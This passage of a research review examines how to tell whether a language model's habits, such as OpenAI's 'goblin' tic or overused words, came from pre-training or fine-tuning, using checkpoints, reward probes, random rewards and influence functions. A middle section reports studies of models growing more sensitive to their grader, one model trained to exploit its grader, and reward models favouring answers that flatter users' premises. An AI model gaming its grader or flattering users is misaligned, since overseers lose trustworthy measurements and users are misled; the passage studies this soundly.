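Some patterns have no example in the data, but the base model produces them easily, as with the stripes. Researchers who have the weights can measure this directly. For an output $y$ and prompt $x$, they compare the trained model $\pi$ with the base model $p_0$:

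$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_t$ is token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Looking at the terms separately can reveal one very unlikely choice that average perplexity would hide. If the base model gives the first word of an unusual opening a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it one in two, that word contributes about 13.1 to the sum.

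The result measures how much training changed the model's output, not whether the pattern is new. A word can contribute 13.1 because training increased the use of a pattern that the base model had already learned but rarely produced for that prompt. As with repeated sampling, the calculation should therefore cover both a short prompt and one that fully describes the pattern.

### Ending the data before a style began

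Another option is to train a model only on works from before a certain date and see whether it can reach a style that came later. *Style-Aware Generative Models* suggests stopping at 1850 and asking whether Impressionism or Cubism would be more surprising to the model. One possible measure is the average surprise over $m$ later paintings $x_j$:

$$S=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_{<1850}(x_j).$$

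Repeating the calculation on pre-1850 paintings that were not used in training would provide a baseline. Without one, a high value might only mean that the later paintings are larger or that their photographs are grainier.

To test reinforcement learning, a researcher could sample the pre-1850 model extensively, train it with a reward and then look for Impressionist pictures. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Finding them would show that the model could reach a style without examples, although the style would be new only to the model. The experiment would have a known target, which the other tests lack.

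The main risk is that later art influences the model indirectly. A web page about a medieval church may include a modern painting of it, and a reward model trained on present-day ratings gives higher scores to some later styles. Abrahamsen and Yao note that images from other AI generators can also bring human styles into a dataset. They avoided these problems by excluding all art, which is easier to check than the date of every picture.

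### How far experts agree

People can notice a pattern that no one thought to measure. In a blind test of style, experts would sort groups of works by style without knowing which model made them, and name any precedents they recognised. They might miss a precedent from a tradition they don't know, so the panel should include people with different specialities.

Judgements of single phrases can be unreliable, as Saakyan and colleagues' study shows. Three writers rated most of the expressions, and their agreement about originality was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what coin-flipping would give. But if each writer had independently called a random 7% of expressions original, they would still have agreed about 87% of the time, mostly on what was not original, for a score of 0.74. Their actual agreement was therefore only slightly above chance at that rate.

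Saakyan and colleagues also used language models as judges. GPT-5's counts of original expressions were slightly better than the Creativity Index at predicting which of two passages experts would prefer. The difference was too small to show that either measure is better, and the passage experts prefer is not necessarily the more original one.

Experts may judge more reliably when they see a whole group of works, because they have many examples of a style to compare. The art history students who compared pictures for Elgammal and colleagues saw only two at a time, which is not enough to tell whether a look recurs.

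### Chartstitch in every test

Suppose a language model trained on text and pictures writes programs that draw. After reward training, it draws everything in chartstitch, a style with nautical contours and red embroidered shadows. Its pre-training data are public and end in 2023, and in this version the textile student posted the forty chartstitch pictures in 2024. The results below are invented but plausible.

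| Test | Result | Does chartstitch look new? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | No program matches in full, but every short command does | Yes for programs, no for commands |
| Creativity Index | 85% of the code is in phrases of five or more tokens that occur on the web | Mostly no |
| Templates, using types of command | Three contours followed by three short stitches occurs in every program and nowhere in the data | Yes |
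| Neighbours by subject | A chartstitch teapot is close to ordinary teapots | No |
| Neighbours by style | The nearest picture is a chart, farther away than almost any held-back picture is from its neighbour | Yes |
| Base model, short prompt | About one picture in a billion | Yes |
| Base model, full description | About one picture in five | No |
| Date | The data end before the student's pictures appeared | Yes |
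| Experts | They group the pictures together, and one recognises the student's work | New to the model, not to history |

These results are consistent with one another. Together they indicate that the model combined familiar parts in a new way and did not copy the combination from the student during pre-training. However, a reward model trained in 2025 might have learned from the student's pictures, so researchers would need to search its training data too.

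The two results from the base model matter most for deciding what reward training did. The base model could already draw chartstitch from a full description, so reward training did not introduce the combination. It made the style consistent and made it the default.

### When the training data are closed

People outside the company that trained a model can't establish that a pattern is absent from its training data unless they can search the data. A search of the public web can find a precedent, but if it finds none, the pattern may still have appeared in a licensed book, a private archive or a page that has since disappeared. Finding a precedent also doesn't prove that the model was trained on it.

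Lu and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-4, whose training data included private material and web pages newer than those in their collection, so they compared its writing with text from three other language models instead. Human novelists scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4 on this version of the index. This shows that GPT-4's writing resembled the other models' text more than the novelists' writing did, but it doesn't show how much of GPT-4's wording appeared in its own training data.

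Even with open data, some patterns are too subtle for a search engine to find, so people have to read a sample. If they read a million random documents and find no example, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three documents in a million contain one. In OLMo's 3.2 billion documents, up to about 9,600 could then contain the pattern.

If the weights are public but the data are not, researchers can measure how often the base model produces a pattern. If both are closed, they can only compare the finished model's output with public text. OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider can search its full training data, so a company could run the searches itself and publish the number of matches without releasing the data.

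## Tracing a behaviour to fine-tuning or to pre-training

A company can search training data that outsiders can't see and inspect its own rewards and saved checkpoints. OpenAI had all of these when its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its researchers traced the habit to a single reward. The case shows what such evidence can establish, and which further checks would be needed to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pre-training.

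### OpenAI's goblins

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Most uses were metaphors, such as calling a software bug a "little goblin". The rise alone wasn't enough to identify the cause, because a new release can change the pre-training, the fine-tuning and the default instructions at once.

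Mentions of goblins became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using the optional "Nerdy" personality. This setting added instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI took this as evidence that the mentions didn't simply reflect a general internet fashion, which would have spread more evenly. But the instructions might have prompted the mentions without any special training, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games.

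OpenAI next examined the rewards, comparing reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with the creature outputs scoring higher in 16. If the datasets were independent, 21 coin tosses would give at least 16 heads only about 1% of the time. But the outputs may have differed in other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness.

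That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins also became more common in answers without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in each. For example, a rise from one answer in 1,000 to one in 100 with the instructions might accompany a rise from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 without them. Shared weights can produce this pattern, because an update that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of "goblin" on every prompt multiplies small probabilities by the same factor.

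Supervised fine-tuning then became a second way for models to learn the habit. Developers often reuse a model's rollouts as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

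OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent.

### Amplification and origin

The evidence that reward training amplified the habit is strong. The reward favoured the words, they became more frequent during training, and they were most common under the rewarded instructions. A second training run that differed only in leaving out the Nerdy reward would test this more directly, but OpenAI reports no such run, and its remedies changed several things at once.

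The pre-training data certainly contained both the word "goblin" and the metaphor, since British airmen were blaming gremlins for mechanical faults by the Second World War. OpenAI doesn't say how often the base model mentioned goblins when given the Nerdy instructions. If it did so in one answer in 200, reward training made an existing habit more common. If it never did so in a million answers, training may have created the habit by combining things the model had already learned, such as folklore and the use of playful metaphors.

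### Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts

The missing base rate is easy to measure when the checkpoints are available, because researchers can give the same prompts to the base model and to each later version. For example, in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward investigated why "delve" suddenly became common in scientific abstracts after the release of ChatGPT. According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), they found no evidence that the model's design, its method of choosing tokens or its raw training data was responsible. Their results were consistent with an effect of human preferences, but they left the question open.

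In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) later compared a small Llama base model with its fine-tuned "Instruct" version. They gave both models the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had each model continue them. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times per million in the Instruct version's. The base figure represents only one or two occurrences in the whole sample, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the increase is far too large to be chance.

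Some of the other increases had nothing to do with style. "Radar" became about 27 times as common because several of the abstracts were about radar and the Instruct model stayed on topic while the base model did not. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) warns that raw frequency can't identify a tic without a comparison to writing with a similar purpose. Juzek and Ward compared the models' output with the real second halves of the abstracts. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those were also more common in its output than in the human-written text.

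To test whether human preferences could explain the increase, Juzek and Ward recruited people, mostly from Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts on the same subject. One abstract in each pair contained more of the overused words, and participants chose it in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons. As with the glossy pictures, even this small preference could matter, because at a KL coefficient of 0.05 it would multiply the odds of the preferred kind of text by about seven. But when the abstract with more of these words included "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time. They may therefore have disliked "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, which counts against the simple account that each word spread because people preferred it.

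The comparison also spans more than one training stage, because the Instruct model had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. A checkpoint between the two stages helps to separate their effects. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, traced the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" through twelve checkpoints from five families of open models, using the same 1,061 prompts. The phrase was more common after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model in all five families. Its frequency rose again after DPO in both families with a DPO checkpoint.

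This doesn't yet explain the commercial models, which used the phrase 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints used it less often than people, so they show the direction of the change, but at much lower rates of use. Peng and colleagues call their evidence observational because each training stage changes both the data and the method.

A model can also learn a habit at one stage of training and show it most often after a later one. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that the open model Tülu 3 had learned from its supervised examples. Later training with DPO and verifiable rewards strengthened some and weakened others in ways the researchers couldn't predict, but the habits generally persisted. A phrase that is most frequent after reinforcement learning may therefore have come from the examples someone chose for supervised training.

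Ordinary prompts can fail to reveal a change in a model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning had made o3 more sensitive to what its grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a compact way of writing loops in Python, while a rival authority, such as the developer, preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' code showed which authority influenced the model more.

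The gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The method also worked on gpt-oss-120b, a model with a known history. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points after another group trained the model to exploit its grader.

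### Describing what a reward model favours

If a habit grows during reward training, the reward model is an obvious possible cause. Peng and colleagues tested five reward models by changing only the order of a sentence, from "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X". They concentrated on contrasts that the context didn't call for. Three of the models scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of the cases that weren't ties, and they still favoured it when a separate judge gave both versions identical quality scores. A fourth favoured the original less strongly. The fifth, InternLM2, favoured the reordered version, yet models in the InternLM2 family used "not X, but Y" more after supervised fine-tuning. In that family, the supervised examples are a likelier source of the habit than the reward model.

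Small edits are a cleaner test than OpenAI's comparison of whole answers, but somebody has to suspect a particular phrase before testing it. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, tried to describe a reward model's preferences without guessing them in advance. One language model writes a set of grading instructions, and another uses them to choose between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then favours instructions that lead to the same choices as the reward model.

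One reward model, trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, rewarded confident answers that accepted the user's premise. It also rewarded concrete results such as code and lists, even when they contained minor inaccuracies. Another, trained on the preferences of experts, rewarded direct answers and penalised menus of options. A third, which scored web pages, rated one with a better layout higher even though its buttons didn't work.

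The written instructions agreed with the first reward model on about 76% of new pairs, and a narrow tic could easily fall among the pairs where they disagreed. Even an accurate description may be too general. The instructions for the first model included "unique phrasing where valuable", which would cover goblins without leading anyone to expect them. Sodhi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether editing such instructions and training against them would remove an unwanted preference from the resulting model.

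### Replacing the reward with a coin toss

A reward model's preference for a habit doesn't prove that the preference was needed to produce it. One way to check is to train again with rewards that contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each solution a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

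Much of the improvement came with a change of style. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. With random rewards, the share reached 95.6%. Solutions with code were more often correct, so this increase raised the score. An instruction to start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

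When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the share of code also rose at first, but it later fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. The comparison shows that the early increase in code did not depend on information about which answers were correct, but the later return to words probably did. These two effects look alike in a single run.

Random rewards can change a model systematically even though their advantages average zero, which Shao and colleagues attribute to clipping. If a token's probability has risen past an upper limit since the model wrote the rollouts, GRPO ignores further rewards for that token but still applies penalties, so the average push is downward. Below a lower limit, the average push is upward. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the token's starting probability. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to cross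 the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. A token that starts at 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6, and the two effects tend to cancel. Training therefore strengthens what the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, accuracy no longer rose reliably, though individual runs still drifted up or down.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gains to leaked test problems instead. When shown the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards produced steady improvement while random rewards produced unstable training and no reliable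 gain. Part of the original gain also came from a low starting point, because Qwen performed badly with the official chat format and training mostly brought it back to the level it reached without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several such studies, arguing that reinforcement learning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

Neither explanation covers all the results. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful, and they found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes it as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

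For tracing a style, the random-reward control matters more than the dispute. If a habit grows as much under random rewards as under the real reward, it didn't grow because the real reward favoured it. Training with random rewards has its own biases, though, so the comparison should also include the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It also needs several runs, because a useless habit can spread by chance.

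### Keeping the reward and changing the base model

Shao and colleagues applied the same rewards to ten models and found that random rewards helped Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. The same reward can also favour opposite styles, depending on what the base model does well. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, wrote code in 92.2% of its solutions, but it was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. Rewarding correct answers made it use less code. Across the rewards that changed how often it used code, switching from code to words accounted for 93.9% of its improvement.

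Models from different families differ in size, data and earlier fine-tuning, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. Checkpoints of one model are more alike. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of ordinary pre-training and one after another 5 billion tokens of selected, more task-focused text. They trained both on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the rollouts, it gained 0.6 percentage points on arithmetic problems and the later one gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7.

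The outputs and scores were identical, so the difference must come from the starting weights. The problems were also newly generated, so leaked answers can't explain it. But individual runs varied widely around the averages, and training each checkpoint only once could have led to almost any conclusion. The later checkpoint, for example, started at 13.5% and reached 80% in one run on the earlier checkpoint's rollouts.

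### Removing data and training again

Researchers can test whether particular data caused a habit by removing the data and repeating the training. This is affordable for small models built for the purpose, but pre-training a commercial model again for every suspected source would cost far too much. A company could more easily repeat only the fine-tuning, for instance after removing the creature examples from GPT-5.5's supervised data.

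Removing one training item at a time usually reveals little. If forty pictures teach a model chartstitch, the other thirty-nine can compensate for the loss of any one, so each picture will appear to have had no effect, even though removing all forty could remove the style. Dai and Gifford found the same redundancy in their image generators.

Branwen objects in *Style-Aware Generative Models* that leave-one-out retraining doesn't show what art would look like if a work had never existed. If parodies can stand in for the *Mona Lisa*, retraining without it shows only that the painting is redundant as data. Branwen would also downweight the painting's descendants, giving direct copies almost no weight and distantly related oil paintings almost full weight, and would repeat the process on resampled data to estimate the uncertainty.

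The objection is sound for questions about cultural credit, but removing a whole group of examples is still the right way to test whether pre-training gave the model a habit. The difficulty is finding every example in the group, including paraphrases and imitations.

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without repeating the training. Let $f(\theta)$ be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a sentence about goblins. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the model's error on training example $z$, $n$ the number of examples, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average error. Removing $z$ changes $f$ by approximately

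$$f(\theta_{-z})-f(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

A large negative value means that the sentence would become much less likely without the example. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change is small. For a model with billions of weights, $H$ is too large to calculate exactly, so researchers have to approximate it. Adding up the estimates for single examples also doesn't account for examples that teach the same thing.

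The formula also treats the training examples as fixed, so it misses a document's effect on the rollouts used in reinforcement learning. If a document about folklore makes goblins slightly more likely, more of them appear in the rollouts, and the reward then amplifies them. *Style-Aware Generative Models* extends its objection to influence functions, because they too trace a model's outputs to items of data rather than to the works that shaped those items.

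Branwen is more critical of treating the most similar training example as the source. Two people may independently paint the *Mona Lisa* as a character from *The Simpsons*, and a similarity search would wrongly connect them. The search is still useful for finding candidate training examples to remove.

### Comparing internal features

A model's internal activations are the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and choosing a token. Some directions in the space of these numbers correspond to recognisable features of the text, such as playfulness. Researchers can run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and compare how strongly each feature appears. If a feature was already in the base model and is more active after fine-tuning, that suggests fine-tuning amplified it. If researchers find the feature only in the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning may have created it.

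One common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the feature from the activations. Mao and colleagues repeat an old objection that the probe is given the right answers during training, so it may learn the task itself. A probe that detects creature metaphors in the base model's activations therefore doesn't show that the base model uses the feature when it writes. Conversely, a method that looks for a limited number of strong features can miss one that is weak in the base model, making it look new.

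Intervening in the model is more informative. Researchers can take the trained model's direction for creature metaphors, $v$, add a multiple of it to the base model's activation $h$ to get $h+cv$, and see what the base model writes. If a small $c$ produces fluent sentences about goblins, the base model already had most of the ability to write them. Fluent sentences at a large $c$ are weaker evidence, since a large enough change to the activation can produce combinations of words that the model would never produce by itself.

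Measurements from a trained model alone can't establish whether a behaviour came from pre-training or fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor of internal activations detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. To attribute this awareness to reinforcement learning, Anthropic would need the same figure for a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning began.

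### Dividing the credit

Suppose OpenAI pre-trained one model on all its data and another on data without creature metaphors, then fine-tuned each with and without the Nerdy reward. These invented figures are the share of Nerdy answers that mention a goblin:

| Pre-training data | Without the reward | With the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Without creature metaphors | 0% | 1% |
| With creature metaphors | 2% | 60% |

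The reward alone adds 1 point and the data alone add 2. If the two effects were additive, the model with both would reach 3%. It reaches 60%, so $60-2-1+0=57$ points come from the interaction of data and reward. Someone who compared only the models with the full data would credit the reward with 58 points, while someone who compared only the rewarded models would credit the data with 59. These estimates add up to 117 points, more than the 60 observed, because both include the interaction.

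Mao and colleagues provide real figures of this kind for arithmetic. They trained an early and a late pre-training checkpoint of OLMo 2, each with random and with correct rewards, and measured the average gain in percentage points:

| Checkpoint | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| After 3,896 billion tokens | 4.3 | 79.5 |

Here the interaction is $79.5-4.3-0.4+0.5=75.3$ points. Correct rewards did not help without enough pre-training, and the model was at only 2.5% after pre-training alone.

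The size of an interaction depends, though, on whether it is measured in percentage points or in odds. A reward under a KL penalty multiplies odds, so its effect in percentage points is small when a habit is rare and large when it is fairly common. Suppose the true rate behind the 0% in the goblin table is 0.02%. A test of 1,000 answers would find no goblins about four times in five. The reward alone then multiplies the odds of a goblin by about 50, and the data alone multiply them by about 100. Together, these factors predict a rate of about 51%, close to the observed 60%, so there is hardly any interaction in odds. To find out whether this is right, researchers would have to sample the model with neither the data nor the reward far more heavily than the other three.
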